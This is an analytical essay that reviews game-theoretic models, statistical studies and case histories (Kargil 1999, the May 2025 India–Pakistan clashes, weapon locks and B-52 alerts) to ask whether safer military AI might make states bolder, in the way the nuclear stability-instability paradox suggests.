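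Schram's model implies that safer AI systems could strengthen deterrence over a minor reef or stretch of border, where the defender would otherwise be afraid to respond, while weakening it over the places both sides care about most. This is roughly the reverse of the concern that safe AI would encourage small acts of aggression. But the defender in the model can only yield or go to war, whereas real governments can also respond to a gray-zone operation with sanctions or harassment of their own. Schram identifies gray-zone conflict as a subject for further study.

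Nuclear danger can also affect how long states are willing to fight. Schram finds that under some conditions, a more dangerous environment leads the defender to seek a quicker and more one-sided war, by committing either more force or less. Schram uses this finding to interpret the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution within about eight days. Nikita Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans might not have had time to intervene. Schram acknowledges that there are many other reasons to end a revolution quickly.

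If fear of escalation encourages short wars, safer AI could encourage longer ones, which would offset some of the safety gained. In Schram's model, shorter wars are safer, and Schram leaves for future research the possibility that rapid decisions themselves increase the risk of escalation. This omission matters a great deal for AI, which may speed up military decisions, and it probably makes fast, decisive operations look safer than they would be.

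### Can changes in behavior cancel the whole gain?

*Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence: The Neutrality of Escalation* (Nalebuff, 1986) presents the strongest form of offsetting. Two sides are fighting a conventional war that might turn nuclear at any moment, and the danger lasts until one backs down. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In this model, changing the rate of escalation leaves the overall chance of nuclear war unchanged, because the sides adjust how long they hold out.

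Suppose a state will accept a total risk of about 5 percent before it gives in. If the risk is 1 percent a week, it holds out for five weeks. If safer equipment cuts the risk to 0.1 percent a week, it holds out for fifty. The accumulated risk is about 4.9 percent in both cases. Its opponent also holds out ten times as long, so the contest lasts ten times as long, with the same likely winner and total risk. Because each side's prospects are unchanged, neither has a new reason to start or avoid a crisis.

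The reasoning requires that danger be the only drawback of holding out and that the value of winning not change with time. Both sides must also know the rate of escalation and be free to continue for as long as they like. Under these conditions, leaders can measure a crisis by its accumulated risk rather than its length, so the weekly rate does not affect how much total risk they accept.

In Jervis's game of chicken, which Johnson applies to AI in nuclear command, drivers compensate for better brakes by taking more dangerous actions, whereas Nalebuff's states compensate by continuing for longer. Both arguments apply only under the brinkmanship model, because a government following the red-line model was not using the danger and so has no reason to restore it.

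### When the offset is incomplete

Even when a crisis doesn't end in disaster, soldiers die, trade stops, and voters lose patience. Suppose the state in the previous example will accept a total expected loss of 5, nuclear war would mean a loss of 100, and each week of confrontation adds a loss of 0.1 from these other harms. At a weekly nuclear risk of 1 percent, it can hold out for about four and a half weeks, with a total risk of about 4.5 percent. At 0.1 percent, it can hold out for 25 weeks, with a total risk of about 2.5 percent. Cutting the weekly risk tenfold therefore cuts the total risk by a little under half. The larger the other losses are, the closer the reduction in total risk comes to tenfold.

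Deadlines also limit how much states can compensate. If the same crisis had to end after ten weeks, a weekly risk of 0.1 percent would add up to at most about 1 percent. *We Haven't Got but One More Day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis with a deadline. In the model, either side can concede each day. If neither does, the chance of catastrophe that day rises from 1 percent on the first day to 100 percent on the thirteenth, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect. Each side knows how bad a catastrophe would be for itself but not for its opponent. Those who fear it most concede early, so the longer the crisis lasts, the tougher each side's opponent is likely to be.

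Dixit and colleagues calculate a cumulative risk of disaster of nearly 60 percent over the whole crisis. They stress that the inputs are informed guesses and that the estimate is not a measurement. The crisis also shows why it is unrealistic to assume that both sides know the danger. Dixit and colleagues suggest that leaders may have underestimated the risk until the near-collisions of the last two days.

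Leaders can only respond to the risk they believe they face. If engineers made military AI ten times safer and nobody in government noticed, the state in the first example would still give in after five weeks, and its total risk would fall to about 0.5 percent. The danger comes from overestimating the improvement. If leaders believed the weekly risk was 0.1 percent when it was really 0.5 percent, they would hold out for fifty weeks and accumulate a risk of about 22 percent. The crisis would be more than four times as dangerous as before, even though the equipment was twice as safe.

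Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, gives two psychological reasons to expect this kind of overconfidence. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, and they tend to see their opponents as more centralized and disciplined than they are. Both biases make an accident seem less likely. Johnson himself worries that AI will make crises so unpredictable that the danger outweighs any bargaining advantage, though he acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive.

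Many conflicts also have little to do with frightening the opponent. Kenkel and Schram use Western military aid to Ukraine as an example. Supplying weapons carries some risk of a wider war, but Western governments do it to help Ukraine fight, not because they expect fear of escalation to make Russia back down. In Kenkel and Schram's broader framework, states choose among limited actions mainly by their direct costs when using more force adds little to the danger of a wider war. If money, casualties or a shortage of weapons already limits how far a government will go, safer AI would lower the risk of escalation without giving that government much reason to go further.

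## What does the record of nuclear-armed rivals show?

In 44 pairs of states, both had nuclear weapons for at least part of the period from 1954 to 2010. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) scored the military conflict within each pair for every year, with 0 meaning no dispute. The average score was 0.25 for pairs with two nuclear states, 0.04 for pairs with one, and 0.01 for pairs with none.

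Rivals that already fight have the most reason to acquire nuclear weapons, so these averages don't show that the weapons cause conflict. Most of the non-nuclear pairs, like Tanzania and Turkey, have little to fight about. Suppose that 10 out of 100 pairs are hostile and each clash five times a decade, while the rest never clash. Five of the hostile pairs then acquire nuclear weapons, and nobody's behavior changes. The nuclear pairs average five clashes a decade and the other 95 average about 0.26, a nineteenfold difference that the weapons did not cause.

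The conflict is also concentrated in a few pairs. Twenty-five of the 44 nuclear pairs had none. India and Pakistan had an average score of 3.54, more than three times that of the next pair, the United States and China. They accounted for roughly a quarter of all conflict between nuclear states but only about 2 percent of the yearly observations, so any average for nuclear pairs depends heavily on this one rivalry.

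### Comparing nuclear pairs with all others

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found statistical support for both halves of the paradox. The study compares pairs of nuclear-armed states with all other pairs of states and examines wars separately from lesser disputes. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply, but the states took more risks in low-intensity disputes. When only one state had them, both disputes and wars became more likely.

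Rauchhaus included every pair of countries, which rules out choosing only the rivalries that fit. But this gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan, and nuclear allies such as France and Britain the same weight as nuclear enemies. Bailo and Goldsmith argue that the harmless pairs make the non-nuclear world look more peaceful than it is. The relevant comparison is with bitter rivals that lack nuclear weapons, and there are very few of those.

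Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reexamined the question with different statistical methods and took account of whether each pair had fought before. They found neither of the effects that Rauchhaus had reported for nuclear pairs. These pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor were they significantly more or less likely to engage in low-level conflict. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. The size of that estimate probably reflects the very small number of relevant cases more than the strength of deterrence.

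Bell and Miller detected no effect, but their result is also hard to interpret because there are so few nuclear rivals. The paradox could raise the number of disputes by a third and still be difficult to detect. Bell and Miller also kept the full set of pairs, so the problem of irrelevant comparisons remains.

Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, between two states when only one had nuclear weapons. They think states widen their interests after acquiring the weapons and so have more to dispute. They reject the explanation that the weapons shield a weaker state while it attacks a stronger one. But their finding may depend on assuming that all pairs of states are comparable. When Suh (2023) dropped that assumption in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, the emboldening effect became much less robust. The deterrent effect was robust, with other states less likely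 to target a nuclear-armed state in a military dispute.

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, likewise found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. They examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and adjusted for two ways in which the sample might be unrepresentative.

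### Having nuclear weapons and having a stable balance

These tests all measure whether states have nuclear weapons, but Snyder's argument is about whether those weapons could survive an attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so a study of possession treats both superpowers as nuclear throughout the 1950s, even though American bombers were still vulnerable then. If insecure arsenals reduce low-level conflict and secure ones increase it, a study that combines them could find no effect because the two cancel out.

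The same distinction applies to AI. Counting the militaries that use AI would not test whether controllable AI makes them bolder, because only some of their systems would be controllable.

The starting dates are uncertain too. Many scholars treat Pakistan as a nuclear state from 1990, eight years before its first test. North Korea first tested a device in 2006, but Bailo and Goldsmith acknowledge that the country did not convincingly show it could put a warhead on a missile until 2013.

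Early and Asal (2018), in *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox*, come closer to measuring the balance. They studied only nuclear-armed pairs from 1950 to 2001, using an index of how far each state could threaten the other's existence. States that could pose such a threat were more willing to start using force, especially under the conditions the paradox describes, but this ability did not protect them from attack.

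This is the most favorable of the broad statistical tests, but the index measures destructive power, and a large arsenal can still be vulnerable. For most of the period, the two superpowers had the most destructive power, but they also had interests to defend on every continent and would probably have used force often anyway. The sample contains only pairs of nuclear-armed states, so it cannot show whether the same rivals would have fought less without nuclear weapons.

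The nuclear balance is hard to measure well. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* criticizes earlier statistical work for using warhead counts to measure nuclear strength and for assuming that governments know the true balance. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, looked at survivability and found that states with an assured second-strike capability won nuclear crises more often, while having the larger arsenal made no clear difference. They warn that the dataset is too small for strong conclusions. Their result also doesn't show whether this capability makes crises more or less frequent, since a state that expects to win may start more of them or may face fewer challenges.

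### Does poor control make a state more careful?

The closest statistical parallel to the question about AI is *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei, 2021), a study of how well states control their nuclear weapons. It examines "nuclear risk", the chance that someone will use a state's nuclear weapons during a conflict without authorization from its political leaders.

The events of November 5, 1956 show where this risk comes from. While Soviet forces were in Hungary and British and French forces were at Suez, American warning centers received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, and a British aircraft shot down there. The jets were a flock of geese, the hundred fighters were a few planes escorting the Syrian president home from Moscow, and the British aircraft had come down because of a mechanical fault. Officers would probably have dismissed such reports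 more easily on an ordinary day.

In Sanaei's model, a non-nuclear state decides whether to threaten a nuclear one over something neither considers worth a nuclear war. The nuclear state can concede or respond. If it responds and the challenger stands firm, they fight, and the war turns nuclear with probability ρ. Only the nuclear state knows ρ, so it wants to keep the risk low while making others believe it is high.

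The model predicts that a higher expected ρ discourages other states from making threats, but also makes the nuclear state less willing to respond if a threat comes anyway, because its leaders fear their own weapons. Sanaei tested this on military disputes since the Second World War, first using a simple index of nuclear risk and then a statistical method that infers the risk indirectly. The results supported both predictions.

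By analogy, a state that gains better control of its AI might face more challenges and answer more of them with force. Both would increase low-level conflict, although answering with force would help the state defend itself. Schram's model of accidental nuclear war has a similar trade-off.

The evidence is indirect, however. Sanaei concedes that nobody can measure nuclear risk directly. A state with weak control over its arsenal may also have a divided government or a poor army, and either could make it cautious. An unauthorized nuclear strike would also be far worse than a drone ignoring an order, so leaders who fear the first may care much less about the second.

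### Building a rivalry without nuclear weapons

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve the problem of irrelevant comparisons by constructing an artificial rival for each real one. Their method, called synthetic control, works in four steps:

1. Choose a real pair and the year in which its second member became a nuclear state.
2. Gather other pairs that had a similar level of conflict before that year and did not both have nuclear weapons.
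3. Find the weighted mixture of those pairs that best reproduces the real pair's earlier conflict, using 21 political, economic, military and geographic factors.
4. Follow the mixture past the chosen year and compare it with what the real pair did.

The gap after the chosen year is the estimated effect of going nuclear. Only three rivalries had enough earlier data. Bailo and Goldsmith also used Powell's model to predict which of them would become more violent. They expected the paradox where the weaker side cared more about the dispute, which they judged to be true of Pakistan and North Korea. They expected no increase in violence between China and India, since neither cared enough about the border to risk much for it.

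| Pair and year | Main parts of the artificial pair | Expected conflict | Actual conflict compared with the artificial pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 1990 | Egypt–Israel (57%), Greece–Turkey (32%), Nicaragua–Costa Rica (11%) | Higher | Clearly higher |
| China–India, 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica (53%), Greece–Turkey (35%), Honduras–El Salvador (12%) | Lower | About the same, near zero |
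| North Korea–United States, 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia (35%), Greece–Turkey (29%), Yugoslavia–Turkey (18%), China–Thailand (17%) | Higher | Lower |

Only India and Pakistan fit the general version of the paradox, and Bailo and Goldsmith point out that scholars study this pair so much because it seems to fit. They conclude that the evidence for a general paradox is weak and that narrowing the theory to Powell's conditions helps only a little.

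Even the positive result has problems. Egypt and Israel make up more than half of the artificial India–Pakistan pair, and they signed a peace treaty in 1979. The artificial pair would therefore look calm in the 1990s whatever effect nuclear weapons have. Bailo and Goldsmith also date the start of the Kashmir insurgency to 1987, three years before Pakistan counts as a nuclear state in their analysis. The insurgency might have led to some of the later violence even if Pakistan had never built a bomb.

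The analysis also gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same fatality score and uses five-year averages. As a result, the years around the Kargil War score higher than those around the wars of 1965 and 1971, although more soldiers died in the earlier wars. The rise after 1990 therefore shows that India and Pakistan clashed more persistently, but it is a poor measure of how much force they used. They fought their largest wars before both had nuclear weapons. More persistent conflict with smaller wars is roughly what the paradox predicts. Schram's model suggests the reverse, a more peaceful nuclear era with more aggressive and decisive wars.

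The two negative results are no firmer. The data on North Korea and the United States include only four years after 2006. In 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors, and North Korea was almost certainly responsible. The conflict score excludes those deaths because the sailors were not American. The data on China and India end before the border crises of 2017 and 2020.

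There was too little earlier data to apply the method to the Cold War rivalries, but Bailo and Goldsmith plotted conflict in them over time. Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union rose soon after the first American bomb in 1945 and showed no clear second jump after the Soviets built their own. Conflict between the United States and China followed a similar course. Soviet–Chinese conflict increased after China became a nuclear power in 1964, then subsided after about two decades. Over a longer period, it was not markedly different from its level before 1949.

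### War by proxy

Most of these studies count clashes between the official forces of two states, so they can miss the kinds of aggression the paradox should encourage most. For example, a state that arms rebels inside its rival's territory may never appear in the data as a party to the fighting.

In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that this omission explains the mixed results of earlier work. They added a measure of indirect conflict to the existing data and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's podcast episode about the study, *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, applies the idea to proxy warfare, covert action and cyber operations.

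The finding suggests that researchers should look for the effects of safer AI in deniable operations as well as open clashes, but it does not establish that nuclear weapons caused the proxy wars. Many nuclear states are major powers with intelligence services, money and foreign clients, and the United States and the Soviet Union would have had reasons to back opposite sides in civil wars even without nuclear weapons. Like the earlier tests, this one measures only whether states have nuclear weapons, so it does not show whether secure arsenals have a different effect.

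### Kargil, 1999

In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the season. From there they could fire on the highway that supplied Indian forces in Ladakh. India discovered them in May and spent two months retaking the heights with infantry, artillery and aircraft, in fighting that killed more than 1,000 people. The Indian government ordered its troops not to cross the Line of Control, although doing so might have let them cut the intruders' supply routes. In July, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after meeting President Clinton in Washington.

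Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before the war, which suggests that the weapons mattered. Kapur's argument about weaker challengers also fits, because Pakistan had less than a fifth of India's overall capabilities on a standard index. On this view, Pakistan was bolder because the danger of nuclear war remained real. Powell similarly argues that the risk of nuclear escalation kept India from using its superior forces, which left Pakistan free to fight on a small scale.

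Some evidence also supports an explanation based on a secure balance. India brought in heavy artillery and its air force, and both governments treated the Line of Control as a limit on India's response. India, which had the stronger conventional forces, won. This fits the red-line model. If greater resolve decides the outcome, as in the brinkmanship model, Pakistan should have done better, because in Bailo and Goldsmith's judgment it cared more about Kashmir. But American pressure also helped end the war, and Pakistan's resolve over Kashmir as a whole may not have extended to a few mountain posts.

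The sharpest disagreement concerns India's restraint. Kapur quotes V. P. Malik, the Indian army chief during the war, as saying that political leaders wanted international support for India's case. Sumit Ganguly, another scholar of the conflict, doubts that foreign opinion could have held back a government with an angry public, an approaching election and few qualms about using force. He concludes that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was the main reason for India's restraint, but concedes that no indisputable public statement proves it. Russell Leng, whom Bailo and Goldsmith cite, thinks there is no solid evidence for any of these claims about Indian motives.

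Evidence about Pakistan's motives is also limited. Kapur cites Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, who said nuclear weapons deterred India because "a conventional war could turn nuclear." Bailo and Goldsmith object that a leader can believe in deterrence without becoming more aggressive. Bhutto was also out of office when Pakistan launched the Kargil operation.

Gerchicoff's *Restraining Kargil* uses the political scientist Joseph Nye's image of a crystal ball to explain why nuclear weapons should prevent wars. Leaders can see in advance that using the weapons would be catastrophic. But the Kargil conflict suggests that leaders may foresee that catastrophe and still misjudge the steps before it. Pakistan's planners, for example, seem to have underestimated how hard India would fight for the heights.

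The surviving evidence does not show which of the two models better describes the reasoning of Pakistan's leaders. Either way, Kargil is a poor test of the claim that a *stable* balance encourages conflict. India and Pakistan had been openly nuclear-armed for about a year, and neither had much experience of managing a crisis as a declared nuclear power.

### May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and Pakistan's Punjab province. The two air forces fought at long range, and India later acknowledged losing aircraft but did not say how many.

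Over the next two days, both sides sent drones across the border and fired artillery over the Line of Control. On May 10, India hit several Pakistani air bases with missiles, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones. The fighting stopped later that day. President Trump announced the ceasefire and credited American mediation, while India said the two militaries had arranged it directly.

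The red-line model explains the start of the 2025 crisis well. After a massacre, India, the stronger side, attacked targets deep inside nuclear-armed Pakistan, apparently expecting that Pakistan would not respond with nuclear weapons. Neither side sent ground forces across the border. The brinkmanship model is more useful for explaining the end of the crisis, when both governments accepted a ceasefire within hours of the most dangerous exchange. India started the open fighting in 2025, whereas Pakistan had started it in 1999, so the same rivalry may produce different kinds of crisis, as Bell and Macdonald's framework allows.

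In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) expects more such episodes. He thinks nuclear weapons will keep the two countries from an all-out war over territory, but not from a cycle of terrorist attacks, military retaliation and escalation. This resembles the paradox, except that Sood denies the balance is stable, because the two countries assign different roles to their nuclear weapons and fail to use their established communication channels in a crisis.

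### Park's "strategic ceiling"

Park (2026) argues in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* that nuclear weapons lowered the threshold for conventional war in 2025, citing the India–Pakistan fighting, the Israel–Iran war and the Russia–Ukraine war. In Park's account, governments believe that nuclear deterrence puts a ceiling on escalation, so they use limited force beneath it to gain prestige, regional influence and domestic support. Park contends that India and Pakistan kept their strikes measured because they understood where the ceiling was.

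Park's argument about India and Pakistan relies on two claims that are hard to reconcile. Park writes that both sides attacked because they were certain the other would not escalate to a full-scale invasion, and that both accepted mediation quickly because of a shared "nuclear anxiety." Leaders could have started out confident and become frightened as the fighting grew, but then the limit on escalation was less certain than they had thought. That would support Jervis's doubts about a dependable limit more than it supports Park's theory.

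Park also suggests that without the nuclear danger, India might have continued its offensive to seek a decisive victory. If so, nuclear weapons made the conflict smaller. They might also have made it more likely to start, but to establish that, Park would need to show that a non-nuclear India would have held back after the Pahalgam killings. India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir in 1947–48 and 1965, when neither had nuclear weapons.

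In the other two wars, the state under attack had no nuclear weapons. Park extends the paradox to these wars by arguing that the balance between the United States and Russia kept outside powers from fighting each other directly. This may help explain why NATO did not send troops to Ukraine, but it is a different claim from Snyder's about two nuclear rivals. Because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, that war cannot be evidence of a change in 2025.

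Another weakness is that Park examines three wars and no comparable rivalries that stayed peaceful, so the study cannot show that nuclear states fought more often than they otherwise would have. Its evidence about what leaders thought is especially weak. Park's notes cite no work published after 2022, and the article quotes no Indian or Pakistani decision-maker on the reasons for the strikes. Park's interpretation of the conflict is plausible, but it adds little to the evidence that nuclear weapons caused it.

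Park's remarks on technology are more directly relevant to AI. Park argues that accurate weapons and real-time intelligence let both sides limit unintended damage and encouraged leaders to believe they could "dial in" the right amount of pain. This would be a separate reason to use force, one that could apply even without a secure nuclear balance. The events of May 2025 cannot separate the two explanations, since both countries had nuclear weapons and precise missiles. Experiments in which people respond to hypothetical drone crises can at least vary one factor at a time.

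Precision does not make the attacker's intentions clear, however. When a missile hits an air base in Rawalpindi exactly as ordered, Pakistani officers still have to decide whether the attack is a limited reprisal or the start of an attempt to disable their command.

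## Is safe AI more like a secure arsenal or a safety device?

The history of nuclear-armed rivals is a guide to AI only if safe AI affects leaders the way a secure arsenal does, and in most respects it doesn't. A secure arsenal restrains a rival by threatening to destroy it, while safe AI removes a source of error from its owner's forces without threatening anyone. If safe AI makes states bolder, the more likely reason is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous.

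### How the two differ

Snyder's paradox depends on both sides having secure arsenals, whereas a navy can make its uncrewed boats dependable whatever its rival does. Both sides still benefit, because an accident at sea endangers both. Suppose a standoff carries a 1 percent chance of accidental war, half of it from each side's machines. If one side perfects its machines, the risk falls to 0.5 percent for both, and either side, even the one that changed nothing, might then push harder in the standoff.

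Snyder also assumed that both sides know neither can disarm the other. Governments can photograph missile silos and count submarines in port, but photographs cannot show whether software is dependable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that even engineers struggle to reconstruct how a generative model reached a decision, and that the models and their training data are often proprietary. Militaries also have reasons to keep their systems secret, which makes it hard to display them as a signal.

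A rival may therefore never learn that a system is safe. That would weaken any effect that depends on shared knowledge but do little to prevent risk compensation, since a driver with new brakes speeds up whether or not other drivers know about them. Hidden safety could even be worse than visible safety, because a confident owner would be putting pressure on a rival that still expects the machines to malfunction.

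Nuclear weapons can also influence a limited conflict without being used in it, while AI is used in the fighting itself. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity because other capabilities run on it. A government that fights more often after buying dependable drones may fear escalation less, or it may have found that the drones are cheap and hit their targets. Researchers would have trouble telling these explanations apart.

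AI might also weaken the arsenals the paradox depends on. Mobile missiles and submarines survive mainly because they are hard to find and track long enough to hit. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that machine learning could help locate them and that autonomous vessels could shadow submarines, although a disarming strike would need this information in real time. According to Lonergan's summary, Edward Geist expects AI to improve deception as well, making it a "fog of war machine" that helps nuclear deterrence hold.

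If Geist is wrong, conventional AI that obeys every order could still give a rival a reason to fire its missiles before losing them. The nuclear balance would then be less stable, which by Snyder's logic might mean fewer small wars. Horowitz (2026) argues that a state that fears for its arsenal may also accept riskier automation.

### Three versions of the claim

Writers who connect AI with nuclear deterrence mean different kinds of AI. The most direct version of the claim concerns dependable AI in conventional forces, for example in drones and command software, while existing nuclear arsenals deter all-out war. Johnson has applied the paradox to this setting in the most detail, and argues in a 2025 policy note that military AI has already intensified its dynamics. But Johnson's scenarios concern AI that weakens human control.

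Few writers argue the opposite, that leaders could grow bolder because the machines behave well. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) come closest in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They observe that major militaries have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly for fear of accidental escalation, and warn that partial advances in safety may persuade governments to deploy such weapons while substantial risks remain.

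In this version, nuclear weapons already provide stability. Safe AI changes only how dangerous it is to act below the nuclear level, so it is a safety device added to both sides' nuclear arsenals, not a substitute for them.

A second version puts dependable AI inside nuclear warning and command. Horowitz and colleagues think that well-designed automation could reduce accidents, relay launch orders faithfully and give leaders more time in a crisis. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further, suggesting that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Out of the Loop Again*, 2025). Lowther and McGiffin wanted to preserve deterrence and did not predict bolder behavior. Johnson does, using Jervis's comparison with car brakes.

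The analogy with a secure arsenal fits only part of this version. AI that filters out false alarms is a safety device, but AI that ensures retaliation even after an attack has killed the country's leaders makes the arsenal more secure, so Snyder's argument applies directly to it. However, automatic retaliation deters by taking the decision away from people, which is hard to reconcile with controllability. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

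A nuclear warning system can also mislead its users while running as designed. *Out of the Loop Again* describes a Soviet system that was biased because officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness.

The third version treats advanced AI itself as a strategic deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose one such arrangement, in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and they compare it to mutual assured destruction. This only partly resembles a secure arsenal. A second-strike force deters because it can survive an attack, whereas people usually fear that one state will get superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task) first and leave the others unable to resist.

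*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. That would end the mutual vulnerability that the paradox assumes. The paper also describes how the original paradox could operate before then. A state might attack a rival's data centers, judging that both sides' wish to avoid nuclear war would keep the fighting limited. In that case nuclear weapons would encourage the attack, whether or not the AI was safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also lists preventive war among the dangers of a race, but doubts that the winner would gain complete domination.

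Visibility is a problem for this version too. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends Cold War ideas, including the paradox, to people thinking about AI, but warns that rivals may not see when the other side crosses an important threshold. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly objects that the United States and China could miss real advances or mistake ordinary activity for a threat.

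### Locks on nuclear weapons

Safe AI in conventional forces has closer precedents than secure nuclear arsenals. One is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1960, members of the US Congress visiting Europe found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs and little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorized takeoff. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. The locks addressed one objection to keeping the bombs on allied aircraft, so they made a risky deployment easier to continue, which is quite different from making the United States readier to fight.

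*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn the basic idea of the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and after the Cold War the United States helped Russia protect its weapons. It withheld comparable technology from China in the 1990s and later from Pakistan.

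Ding attributes part of the difference to the technology. An official can explain a simple concept in a speech, but sharing a complex system requires engineers from both countries to work closely together and pass on unwritten knowledge, which is difficult without trust. The methods for making military AI dependable are probably closer to the complex end, so a government might struggle to make a rival's AI safer even if it wanted to.

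The debate over supplying Pakistan with locks for its nuclear weapons raised a worry much like the one about AI. Analysts believed that Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and perhaps in pieces. This made theft and unauthorized use harder, but it slowed any launch. Good locks could provide much of the same protection without the delay, so critics feared that supplying them would encourage Pakistan to keep assembled weapons with its forces. Supporters replied that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway, and that locked weapons would then be safer than unlocked ones. Both sides could be right, since locks might increase the danger in peacetime but reduce it in a crisis.

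After September 2001, the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but it did not supply the locks it uses on its own. David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported this in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007). The obstacles included American legal concerns and Pakistani suspicion that the locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

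Pakistan said it had developed its own code locks, and in 2011 it tested Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile that would have to operate near the front. This sequence matches what the critics feared, but Pakistan presented Nasr as a response to Indian plans for a rapid armored attack, which would have been a reason to build it with or without locks.

### Bombers on airborne alert

If safety encourages states to keep weapons readier, accidents should discourage it. From the early 1960s, the US Strategic Air Command kept some nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. In January 1966, one collided with a tanker aircraft near Palomares, Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. There was no nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The United States then reduced the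 flights. In January 1968, another armed B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the Air Force ended the routine flights.

Accidents were only one reason for the change. By 1968 the United States had many missiles in silos and submarines that were likely to survive an attack, so airborne bombers mattered less. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara already wanted to cut the flights. The episode fits the idea that visible danger makes a military more careful, but it cannot show how much the danger mattered. The risk of a crash had also existed for years before leaders acted on it.

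In October 1969 President Nixon secretly ordered a nuclear alert that included flights by armed B-52s, hoping to convince Soviet leaders that he might do something reckless over Vietnam. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri found in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that military commanders, who did not know the alert's purpose, took some dangerous steps that the White House had not intended. The alert won no visible concession, but it shows that a government practicing brinkmanship may resume a risky activity because it is risky.

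The Thule bomber was part of a safety measure. Its crew was watching a radar station that warned of Soviet missiles, so that if the station went silent, they could report whether an attack or a technical fault had caused it. Sagan observed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that if the plane had crashed into the station, the sudden silence might have looked like the start of an attack.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan added that people who trust a backup may run the system harder. Adding a second AI program to check the first could introduce new kinds of failure and encourage officers to delegate more.

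### Missile defense

A device that protects its owner can also change how hard the owner bargains. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) modeled a crisis between the United States and a small nuclear state. The United States decides whether to intervene, and the other state decides whether to resist. If neither backs down, they engage in brinkmanship.

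Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of nuclear attack it will run in order to prevail. Let w be the value of prevailing, s the cost of submitting, d the cost of suffering a nuclear attack, and e the effectiveness of the defenses, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The United States then behaves as if its resolve were:

(w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d)

The following table uses invented values, with w = s = 1 and d = 100. The last column is the accepted risk of attack multiplied by the chance that the defenses fail.

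| Effectiveness of defenses | Highest accepted risk of attack | Resulting risk of being hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| 98% | 66.7% | 1.3% |

If defenses stop 90 percent of attacks, the United States will accept about nine times the original risk of attack, so the highest risk of being hit that it will accept hardly changes.

These are limits, and a state may not have to go that far. But Powell also finds that the actual risk rises. Without defenses, the United States seldom presses the crisis hard if the small state clearly has more at stake. Defenses make it more willing to do so, and neither side can then be sure which is more resolved. As defenses improve, the chance that a nuclear weapon hits the United States increases until they are very good, and the chance of an attack falls below its original level only when they are nearly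 flawless. American leaders in the model know how well the system works and accept more danger for a better chance of getting their way.

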